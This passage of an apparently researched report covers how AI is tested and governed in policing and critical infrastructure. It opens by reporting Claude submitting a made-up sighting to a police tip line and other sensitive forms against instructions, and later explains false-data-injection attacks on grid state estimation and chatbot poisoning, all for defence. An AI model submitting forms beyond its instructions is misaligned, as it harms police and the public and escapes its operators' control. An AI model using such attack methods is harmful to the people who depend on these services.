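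A list of people with a motive would have missed this event, as it would have missed the Medicare breach. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms when it should not have. Novaknown reports that the company had told the model not to "submit anything destructive". The model therefore had to judge whether a made-up sighting was destructive. A software rule that blocked every form submission would not have depended on the model's judgement.

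The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. A genuine witness's message in the spam folder could have gone unread for as long, so someone should regularly check a sample of its contents.

A deliberate attack could involve many more tips. Suppose a force receives 20 genuine tips a day and has time to read 60. If a program adds 500 plausible fake tips a day, staff can read only about 12% of the total, and the backlog grows by 460 a day. Requiring proof of identity would stop many of the fake tips but would also deter frightened witnesses. The force could instead prioritize tips containing details it has not published, which would have put Claude's tip near the bottom. It should also look for independent evidence before it stops or searches anyone because of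 an anonymous tip. To test the service, staff could send marked tips in the style of a nervous witness and measure how many reach a detective in time.

### Rules in force

The UK had no law specifically on police facial recognition when the government opened a consultation in December 2025. One proposal was a regulator that could set standards and investigate misuse or hacking, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Until Parliament legislates, forces must follow general law on human rights, data protection and equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased, so a UK force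 cannot rely on its supplier's assurances alone.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. The Act also bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It does not ban forecasts of where crime will happen, so police can still lawfully use patrol software with a feedback loop.

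The US has no federal law specifically on police facial recognition, and state rules vary widely. In Maryland, a face match cannot be the only basis for an arrest. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that a defendant was entitled to information about the software that had identified him, including its error rates. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI has drafted a report and to keep the first draft. Washington State goes furthest on testing by requiring suppliers to give independent testers a way to check the software for accuracy and for differences between groups.

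## National infrastructure

Software in a power grid or waterworks can disconnect a line or open a valve within seconds, whereas in a hospital or police force a person usually has a chance to catch an AI system's mistake before it harms anyone. Engineers call the computers that monitor and control physical processes operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology that handles email, bills and other records.

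| AI use | Loss to start from | Likely cause | Fault to inject | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: forecasting demand | Homes and hospitals lose electricity | A heatwave unlike the training data; false readings | Temperatures 3°C too low | An engineer adjusts yesterday's demand |
| Water: scheduling pumps | Taps run dry, or a tank overflows | A stuck sensor; a bad update | A tank reading that never changes | Fixed start and stop levels |
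| Transport: timing traffic lights | An ambulance cannot get through | Roadworks; a faulty camera | A camera image frozen on an empty road | Fixed timings |
| Communications: routing calls | People cannot reach the emergency services | An update that misroutes traffic | A false report that a working link is down | Routes that engineers chose beforehand |

The time available for a fallback to take over ranges from seconds to days. A city can leave its traffic lights on fixed timings for days, and a full water tower can supply homes for a few hours. A grid that loses a large power station has to replace the power within seconds, so its fallback must be automatic.

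AI also depends on the services it helps to run. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that it needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator's forecasting model might run in a distant data centre with its own generators, but the links to that data centre could fail in the blackout the operator is trying to end. Drills for restoring power should therefore assume the AI is unavailable.

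### The levels of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the physical process up to the company's offices. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partners in five other countries use it in their joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The first three columns below follow the guidance, and the last applies them to a waterworks:

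| Level | Equipment | Typical AI use | Possible effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Mainly a source of data for models | A faulty sensor misleads every level above |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or process | Small trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads | A pump stops at once |
| 2 | Control screens and supervisory systems | Models that detect early signs of equipment faults | An operator shuts down a healthy pump |
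| 3 | Site-wide systems and stored records | Predicting maintenance; advising operators | Engineers postpone an urgent repair |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse exported data | A manager plans from a false figure |

Prediction models mostly work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. Errors at the lower levels, near the equipment, take effect sooner, so staff have less time to catch them. Errors at the higher levels can spread further, because one bad maintenance rule might apply to every pump the company owns.

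A diagram of the levels can also be out of date. CISA warns that some suppliers now build AI into field equipment, and that this AI may need an internet connection. A device that needs one sits at level 1 on the diagram but exchanges data with a company outside the plant. The team should ask each supplier which products contain AI, where the model runs and how to switch it off.

### What the joint guidance recommends

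The guidance lists the risks of AI and the likely effects of each on a plant. The risks include poor sensor data, drift, staff forgetting how to run equipment by hand, alarms that distract operators, and attacks such as prompt injection.

A company can estimate the burden of false alarms before it buys a detector. Suppose a model checks 200 sensors once a minute and wrongly flags 0.5% of the readings:

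200 × 1,440 × 0.5% = 1,440 false alarms a day

If a model checks 288,000 readings a day and wrongly flags one in 200, it raises a false alarm every minute, and operators would soon ignore its alarms. To raise only two false alarms a day, it could wrongly flag no more than one reading in 144,000. CISA advises operators to compare the false alarms they expect with how often real faults occur.

Testing should proceed in stages. Engineers begin with a rough simulation, which lets them try many versions quickly, and then move to realistic equipment outside the live plant. This can include hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects a real controller to a computer that simulates the rest of the plant. When the controller sends its usual commands, the simulator calculates how the water level, for example, would respond and returns matching sensor signals. Engineers can then simulate a burst pipe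 without causing a flood. They may also find faults that a software-only test would miss, such as a controller that ignores its sensors for four seconds after a restart.

A simulator can behave differently from the plant it models. If a worn valve takes 30 seconds to close and the simulated one takes 10, the test will make the system look safer than it is. Engineers should measure such times on the real equipment and repeat the test with the longest ones.

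CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes selected readings out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the control network, so that an attacker can't use the AI to get into the plant. A data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction, can enforce this. The arrangement suits forecasting and maintenance, where a person reads the result and decides what to do, but not an AI that runs a pump, which has to send commands back. Even with a diode, an engineer who trusts a bad recommendation can act on it in the plant, so the team should mark a trust boundary where the engineer receives the AI's output.

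CISA also tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. Suppose a demand forecast is wrong by more than 10% in one hour out of 50, just by chance. A rule that switched the AI off after one such hour would trigger about every two days. If the errors were independent, a rule that required three such hours in a row would trigger only once in 125,000 hours, or about 14 years. Errors are usually not independent, because a heatwave, for example, can spoil the forecast all afternoon. The operator should therefore count how often the rule would have triggered on past data. To use the three-hour rule, it must also be able to tolerate three hours of bad forecasts.

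The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because a model can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved greatly since December 2025, which weakens that reason. But a company would still have to show how rarely the model fails, and testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that dangerous equipment requires.

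### What the guidance leaves open

The agencies say that operators should move AI into a live plant only after "sufficient" testing, without defining the word. They give no threshold values either. This is partly unavoidable, since the right limit for a dam would make no sense for a railway, but it leaves the operator with most of the hard decisions:

| The guidance asks for | The operator still has to decide | Example for a water demand forecast |
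|---|---|---|
| Sufficient testing | Which conditions to cover, and what counts as a pass | A year of past data, including the hottest and coldest weeks |
| A threshold for leaving the AI | Its value, and how long to wait | Errors above 10% for three hours running |
| A return to ordinary control | How quickly, and who may restart the AI | Within a minute; the shift engineer approves a restart |
| A human in the loop | What that person checks, and in how much time | A comparison with yesterday's demand, within 15 minutes |

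The human in the loop is the weakest of these safeguards at the lower levels. CISA cautions that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

In a worked example in the guidance, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk it records is that staff might replace equipment too early. It misses the main danger, which is that the AI gives no warning and the generator fails while people depend on it. A team that started by identifying possible losses would have considered that error first. The company also wants false alarms to be "rare" but doesn't set a number.

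### False readings that agree with each other

Both the AI and the people who supervise it depend on sensors. Power grid operators have a standard check for bad readings, called state estimation. Software uses a model of the grid to find the electrical state that best fits the readings from many meters, then compares each reading with the value that this state implies. A large difference, or residual, suggests that a meter is wrong.

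Suppose two meters measure the same flow and should both read 100. If one reads 110, the best estimate is 105. Both readings are 5 away from it, and the software raises an alarm. If both read 110, the best estimate is 110 and both readings match it, so the software raises no alarm even though the estimate is wrong by 10.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the general condition. In a simplified, linear model of a grid:

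z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the true state and e is the meters' ordinary error. H is a table of numbers, fixed by the grid's layout, that converts any state into the readings it should produce. The software calculates an estimate x̂ of the state and accepts the readings if the overall size of the residual, z − Hx̂, is below a threshold.

Now suppose false data a changes the readings to z + a. The change passes the check if, for some shift c in the state:

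a = Hc

The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as the old one. False data therefore passes whenever it matches what the meters would show if the grid were in a different state. In the two-meter example, c is 10 and both readings rise by 10.

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids. In the largest, with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually falsify one chosen part of the state by altering 10 of them. But the attacker would need to know the grid's configuration, which is hard to obtain, and to change the readings before the software used them. The study covered only the linear model, which ignores part of the physics.

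Accidental errors can satisfy the same condition. If two meters take their signal from the same badly calibrated transformer, both will be wrong by the same amount and the check will not detect the error.

### Defences, and what AI adds

An operator can rule out these attacks in the linear model by protecting enough meters to determine the whole state, because any false state would then require a change to at least one protected meter. The largest test grid has 299 unknowns, so its operator would have to protect at least 299 meters, or 27% of the total. Protecting fewer meters still helps if they are near hospitals and major substations.

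Meters that use separate communication channels also make it harder for an attacker to falsify readings consistently. Keeping the grid's configuration secret is a less dependable defence. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) cites several attacks designed to work without full knowledge of the configuration.

Many researchers have trained models to catch what the residual check misses. A model that has learned a grid's daily pattern might flag a state that is consistent but odd, such as midday demand at three in the morning. It has much less evidence to use if the false state looks ordinary. Attackers can also target the detector. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) cites a 2024 attack on neural networks trained to locate false data. The 2026 paper evaluates detectors on several testbeds and controls for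 leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and inflates the score. A buyer should ask whether a supplier did the same, and whether anyone has tried the detector on a grid it was not trained on.

Attackers can distort electricity demand forecasts by tampering with data that the grid operator may not own. In 2019, Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang showed in simulations that false temperature data alone could push standard demand forecasts up or down, even if the attacker knew nothing about the forecasting model. Suppose demand on a hot day rises by 2% for each degree, and the temperature feed reads 3°C too low. On a grid with 20,000 megawatts of demand, the forecast would be about 1,200 megawatts too low, roughly the output of a large power station.

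The operator can compare the weather feed with a second service and its own thermometers. It should also keep doubtful readings out of its retraining data, as a bank should with doubtful recent payments.

### Limits that do not depend on the AI

Because no detector catches everything, engineers can put a simple controller between the AI and the equipment. The controller lets through commands that keep the equipment within a safe range and overrides any that would take it outside that range.

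Suppose an AI schedules a pump that fills a water tower, so that it runs when electricity is cheap. The tank is 5 metres deep and has a floor area of 200 square metres. The pump delivers 6 cubic metres a minute, which raises the level by 3 centimetres a minute if nobody is using water. The pump takes up to two minutes to stop, and the level sensor may read 5 centimetres too low. The controller therefore needs this much room below the rim:

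(2 × 3) + 5 = 11 centimetres

It must stop the pump by the time the reading reaches 4.89 metres, and the company chooses 4.85.

The tank must also keep 2 metres of water for firefighting. At peak demand, people use 5 cubic metres a minute, which lowers the level by 2.5 centimetres a minute. The pump takes four minutes to reach full flow, and the sensor may read 5 centimetres too high:

(4 × 2.5) + 5 = 15 centimetres

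The controller starts the pump at 2.15 metres, regardless of the AI's commands. Between 2.15 and 4.85 metres, a hijacked model, a bad update or an unintentional error can do only limited harm.

A lower limit on the tank's water level may still allow too much harm. An AI that kept the tank at 2.15 metres would leave only 86 minutes of water at peak demand if the power failed. If the company's impact tolerance required three hours, the lower limit would have to rise to 4.65 metres. The AI could then vary the level by only 20 centimetres and would save very little money, so the company might decide not to use it. The AI could also wear out the motor by switching it on and off every few minutes, so a separate limit on starts per hour is needed.

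The controller should have its own sensor, processor and power supply, and the AI should have no means of changing the controller's settings. If both relied on one level sensor, a single false reading would mislead both. The company must also decide what happens when the controller's own sensor fails. Switching the pump off would eventually empty the tank, although switching off is safe for many other machines. It might be better to run the pump on a fixed timetable until an engineer arrives.

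A limit on each device may not protect the whole system. A charger that draws 5 kilowatts is harmless to the grid, but if a bad update made 200,000 of them start together, demand would jump by 1,000 megawatts even though each charger stayed within its own limit. The company that manages them also needs a limit on how fast their total demand can change, and the grid operator should help to set it.

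### Testing the limit

The controller's rules are simple enough for engineers to check completely, which nobody could do with the AI. The water level has 500 possible values in centimetres, the pump is on or off, the command is start, stop or none, and the sensor works or has failed. That makes 500 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 6,000 cases, and a computer can run all of them in minutes.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests then show whether the real controller obeys its rules in time:

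| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Replace the AI with a program that always orders the pump to run | The pump stops before the simulated tank overflows |
| Replace it with one that always orders the pump to stop | The level never falls below 2 metres |
| Freeze the AI's level reading while the simulated tank fills | The controller's own sensor stops the pump |
| Restart the controller while the pump is running | The tank stays within its limits throughout |
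| Try to change the limits from the AI's account | The controller refuses and raises an alarm |
| Disconnect the AI | Ordinary control takes over within a minute |

Some tests need the real plant. Engineers should time how long the pump takes to stop, and trigger the sensor to confirm that it works. A safety sensor can fail without anyone noticing, because it isn't triggered in normal operation. If it fails once in 50 years and staff test it once a year, the failure will go unnoticed for six months on average, so the sensor will be out of action about 1% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.08%.

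The calculations need repeating after any change to the equipment. A pump with twice the flow would need 17 centimetres of room below the rim instead of 11, and the 4.85-metre limit would no longer prevent an overflow.

### NIST's planned profile

More specific American guidance may come from NIST. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) published a concept note on 7 April 2026 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would adapt NIST's voluntary framework to these sectors. The planned profile would cover the need for fail-safe operation, graceful degradation and deterministic behaviour, where a system always responds to the same input in the same way. The concept note's examples include robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, which would work much like the limit on the pump.

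The note asks operators and suppliers to describe their uses of AI and the gaps in existing guidance, but it sets no requirements or test methods. NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* invites them to join a mailing list and informal discussions. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed only the concept note, and the framework itself was under revision. A company buying AI now should therefore write its own limits and pass marks rather than wait.

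### Attackers who use AI

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The attackers use AI to automate much of an intrusion, from surveying the target to stealing its data. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure organisations.

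The FBI's technical details concern logins, cloud services and stolen data rather than pumps or switches. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* goes further, claiming that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers. The coalition is an industry group whose members include security companies, and it drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Such discussions can show what worries practitioners, but not how often these attacks succeed.

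An attack can stop a service without reaching the equipment that delivers it. In May 2021, criminals used ransomware against the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and began restarting it five days later.

Because AI-enabled attacks move so fast, the FBI recommends that software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, before a person reviews the case. Plants need to apply this advice with care, because a mistaken isolation that would only lose an office some working time could cut off a waterworks control room from a pump that needs attention. Engineers should decide in advance which connections the security software may cut, and confirm that each pump can run safely without them.

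The FBI recommends automated attack testing, but automated scans can crash old controllers, so a water company should first run them on a hardware-in-the-loop copy, which connects real controllers to a simulated plant. On the live site, the company can disconnect the business network for an afternoon and see whether staff can keep the water flowing.

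## How current practice compares with what these settings require

There is little public evidence about how organisations in these four sectors test their AI. Most surveys cover model developers from any industry. The most thorough official audit examined risk assessments by US government agencies, not the AI systems themselves.

### What practitioners report

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Poisoning was their largest concern, and 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The interviews predate the wide use of language models, and they covered how prepared people felt without testing whether an attack would work.

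Before their larger survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, of whom 18 worked in healthcare and about seven in finance or insurance. Twenty-four of the 139 (17.3%) said that somebody had got round one of their AI systems or workflows, but when asked what had happened, only five described an attack on machine learning. Three of these were evasion, but in two, both involving image recognition in self-driving vehicles, the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other two were poisoning. In one, a partner company's staff, who labelled training data, feared that automation threatened their jobs and stalled or sabotaged the work.

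Five out of 139 is 3.6%. The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts and online groups, so the sample was not random. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Respondents also couldn't report a backdoor that nobody had found.

In one survey of concern about attacks on AI systems, researchers included an invented attack, in which training data deletes the finished model, to see whether people would worry about anything they were asked about. On average, respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some said they were highly concerned about it. Surveys of concern are therefore a weak guide to the threats organisations face.

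*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is newer but much smaller, with 12 professionals and 15 students. The researchers recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. Five of the 12 professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. People with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. But ten of the 12 professionals had worked with machine learning, so the comparison by work experience included only two who hadn't.

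The study found no evidence that company policies deal properly with these attacks, but it had only 12 respondents, far too few to show that the policies are bad.

The students tried two hacking challenges, one of which was to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it misunderstood orders for a particular cookie. Fourteen of the 15 had entered hacking contests before. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from those contests, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. The students and professionals answered different questions, so despite its title the study can't measure a gap between industry and academia.

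Official surveys cover more organisations but contain little about testing. In a UK government survey published in 2024, nearly half of the businesses that used AI had no security practices specific to it. The Bank of England's 2026 survey counted the AI agents that financial firms use and recorded what firms expect from attackers. Neither survey shows whether firms' tests were hard enough to find weaknesses.

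### The audit of US infrastructure assessments

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews 17 assessments of the risks of AI, covering 16 critical infrastructure sectors and one subsector. The sectors include healthcare, finance, energy, water and emergency services, a category that includes the police. An executive order of October 2023 had given the nine responsible agencies 90 days to write the assessments.

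GAO scored each assessment on six activities that it considered the foundation of such work:

| Activity | Assessments that fully did it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Identify the potential risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify defences | 16 |
| Match defences to risks | 0 |

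Sixteen assessments had a full list of defences, but no agency had worked out the size of the risks those defences would reduce, and only one assessment gave any likelihoods. A reader therefore could not tell which defence to fund first.

GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat is capable of exploiting a vulnerability, which is close to the ease of exploitation that the FDA asks device makers to assess. An agency could therefore have rated likelihood as "high", "medium" or "low", with a reason for each rating, even if it could not know how likely an attack was.

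The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, among other things. GAO also found that guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not fully covered all six activities. DHS issued a new template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed to fix the remaining gaps.

DHS has not yet carried out the recommendation, which GAO still lists as open with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, more than two years after the audit. In February 2026, DHS said it had paused work under a 2024 memorandum on infrastructure security while the government reviewed its policy. It did not expect final guidance until June 2026, and agencies would need more time after that to plan and act. The president had already revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which ended the duty to repeat the assessments every year.

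The audit covered documents that agencies wrote about whole sectors, so it does not show whether a particular water company had an excellent threat model at the time or none at all.

### Duties that apply across sectors

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed binding duties, which fall mainly on the provider, normally the company that develops the system. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those for emergency triage, credit scoring, many police uses, and safety components in water, power and road traffic, but not fraud detection.

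Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. If the referral assistant were high-risk, the threshold might be one missed urgent letter in 1,000. The Act lets the provider choose that number and decide how many letters to test to support it.

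Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoning, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as possible ways to achieve robustness, so it does not require every provider to have such a plan, and it does not require anyone to rehearse one.

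The hospital, which the Act calls a deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use many of these systems. The Act does not require anyone to cover the model, the scanner and the booking clerks in one threat model, or to measure how long the return to manual work takes.

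None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by 29 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. The duties that took effect on 2 December 2026, as listed by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, concern new prohibitions and synthetic content rather than testing.

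Many systems already on the market will be exempt after those dates until their design changes significantly. The original Act still required systems for public authorities to comply by August 2030. For other systems, the exemption gives suppliers a reason to put off significant design changes, even ones that would make a product safer.

The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI as EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary, though a buyer can write it into a contract. Its requirements for operators go further than the AI Act's. Developers and operators should both analyse threats, and both should write and test an incident plan and a recovery plan. Operators should test the system before deploying it, with the developer's help, and developers should treat a major update as a new version that needs its own security tests. The standard recommends but does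 not require independent testers, and it sets no pass mark.

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Its advice is arranged under the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation can use the profile to check that it has not overlooked recovery, for example, but the advice is voluntary and describes outcomes to aim for.

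The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller draft during the year. NIST held three working sessions in April and May. Its *Cyber AI Profile* project page still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft.

DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, is a useful comparison, because it is both binding and specific:

| Rules | Binding? | Do they name a test? | What they leave open |
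|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | They require tests before sale, without naming a method | The threshold, the amount of evidence and what is "appropriate" |
| ETSI baseline | No, unless a contract adopts it | Security tests before release, before deployment and after major updates | How strong the attacker should be, and what counts as a pass |
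| NIST's profile | No, and still a draft | No | How to reach each outcome |
| DORA | Yes, since January 2025 | Yes, attacks on live systems at least every three years for selected firms | Whether the firm's AI is in scope |

### Requirements, evidence and unknowns

The next table compares these rules with the evidence about practice, including what is publicly known about the four sectors. Many organisations keep their tests confidential, so an entry of "little public evidence" does not mean that they fail to do the work.

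| Requirement | What the rules require | What evidence shows is done | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-service threat model | Risk management by the provider (AI Act); threat analysis by developer and operator (ETSI) | None of the 17 US sector assessments fully evaluated the level of risk | How many operators include staff, suppliers and the fallback |
| Adaptive testing | Measures against listed attacks "where appropriate" (AI Act) | Researchers broke most of 12 published defences, whose developers had mostly reported very low attack success rates | How many systems in use have faced an attacker who knows the defence |
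| Outage drill | A tested recovery plan (ETSI); important services kept within impact tolerances (UK banks and insurers) | Financial authorities run exercises; little public evidence from hospitals or police | How often staff practise with the AI switched off |
| Evidence matched to the claimed failure rate | Tests against thresholds set in advance (AI Act) | US health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients | How many suppliers' claims rest on enough cases |
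| Retest after change | Fresh tests after major updates (ETSI); a new assessment after substantial modification (AI Act) | Little public evidence | How many changes suppliers make without telling operators |
| Independent review | Self-assessment for most stand-alone systems (AI Act); independent testers recommended (ETSI) | A national laboratory tested UK police face recognition, but one set of results took about 21 months to appear | How often a reviewer can delay a launch |
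| Incident sharing | Providers report serious incidents to authorities (AI Act) | Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach after 84 days | How many incidents nobody notices or reports |

Outside finance, the gap between what these services need and what the rules require is widest for outage drills. The published evidence on adaptive testing is stronger, but it comes from laboratories. It gives buyers good reason to doubt a supplier's figures, though it doesn't show what share of suppliers test badly.

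### Why the gaps persist

The explanation practitioners give most directly is a lack of skills. Grosse and colleagues report that 82% of the 139 people surveyed said they knew about machine learning, but only 34.5% said they knew about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. A team without this knowledge is likely to reuse old attacks because it can't write new ones. However, a shortage of specialists cannot explain why the hospital has not run an outage drill, which requires only clinicians, a stopwatch and permission to disconnect the assistant.

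Suppliers also withhold access. The hospital can't inspect the data behind its language model, and a supplier may forbid outsiders to attack its service. Under the AI Act, most companies that supply components for a high-risk system will have to agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical access they will give. The hospital isn't party to that agreement, so it still has to negotiate its own. Even without access to the model, the hospital can change the labels the model returns and see whether anyone notices.

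Missing incident data makes it hard to estimate how often attacks happen. David Hinchman, who directed the GAO audit, said at the time that record-keeping had only just begun, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST says the remaining work includes collecting evidence, sharing information and settling what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

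Slides from that workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish reporting an incident to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge. That exchange is among developers of the most advanced models, researchers, governments and civil society, and would not obviously include a hospital that uses such a model. Reports under the AI Act also go to authorities, so a hospital might not learn about a bad update at another hospital in time for the warning to help.

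Still, a lack of data excuses a missing number better than it excuses a missing ranking, which needs only rough estimates.

Weak incentives account for more of the gaps. Suppose a test costs the hospital €20,000 a year and would prevent €50,000 of harm on average, so it is worth running. If patients bear four-fifths of that harm and the hospital never compensates them, the hospital spends €20,000 to save itself €10,000. A supplier may have even less reason to pay for the test, because a good accuracy score is more likely to sell the product than a list of successful attacks. In the survey by Kakkad and colleagues, about two-thirds of the professionals thought security measures would mainly affect a model's accuracy.

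The survey of 139 practitioners fits this explanation too. Organisations had more protective measures in place if someone had already got round their AI, or if they expected an attack within a year. Organisations may wait for an incident before they spend money, or those with better monitoring may notice more incidents. The survey can't separate the two.

When operators neglect work they could do alone, such as drills and sampling, the most likely reason is a lack of incentive. A lack of skills and access matters more when they don't test attacks on the model itself. A rule that only required more testing would therefore lead to more drills, but it would not train anyone to attack the model or make suppliers give access to it.

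### The case against more duties

Some people object that new duties would keep useful systems from those who need them. For example, a hospital that spends six months testing a tool goes without it during that time, and the tool might find cancers its radiologists miss. The EU accepted a version of this argument when it postponed the high-risk rules. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was that companies should have the standards and guidelines before they have to comply. Without them, a company may spend months trying to work out what "appropriate" means and still get it wrong.

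Whether delay does more harm than good depends partly on how long a bad system would otherwise stay in use. Suppose a hospital is considering four scanning tools. Three would each find 20 extra cancers a year, and the fourth would miss 20 that radiologists would have found, but nobody knows which is which. If the hospital tests all four for six months, patients lose 3 × 10 = 30 early diagnoses. Without the tests, the bad tool would miss 30 cancers in 18 months, so the tests are worth the delay if the hospital would have taken longer than that to notice the problem. Some poor systems do stay in use that long, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model did.

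The hospital can also shorten the delay by letting the referral assistant raise a letter's urgency, but not lower it, until the test results arrive. Patients would then get part of the benefit during the tests.

Another objection is that duties about AI take staff away from basic security. If a hospital has one security engineer and a hundred unpatched servers, a new duty to write about membership inference could make its patients less safe. Practitioners in the 139-person survey seem to agree that basic security matters most. When asked for their most pressing security challenge, they named ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. One respondent said that traditional attacks still seemed the most common. The technical details in the FBI's December warning also concern ordinary security.

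This is a good argument for doing the basic work first, but a weaker one against the tests themselves, because many of them serve both purposes. Restricting the assistant's permissions limits the damage from a stolen password or hidden text, and a drill with the network off prepares staff for ransomware.

Hospitals could reduce the work further by sharing a test. If 50 hospitals use the same assistant and each spends 150 hours reading the 2,995 urgent letters for a full test, they spend 7,500 hours in total. If they ran that test once and each hospital then spent 15 hours on 299 of its own poor scans, the total would be 900 hours. The shared letters would have to come from many hospitals, and a clinic with unusual referrals would still need its own test.

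The GAO audit supports the critics on one point, because the agencies submitted all 17 required assessments but none fully evaluated risk. More requirements of that kind would probably just produce more documents. A requirement to show a result is harder to meet with paperwork alone. For example, a regulator could require a hospital to switch off its AI assistant on a day the regulator chooses and report how long the last urgent letter waited. This test would take half a day, require no access to the supplier's model and let the hospital decide how to pass.
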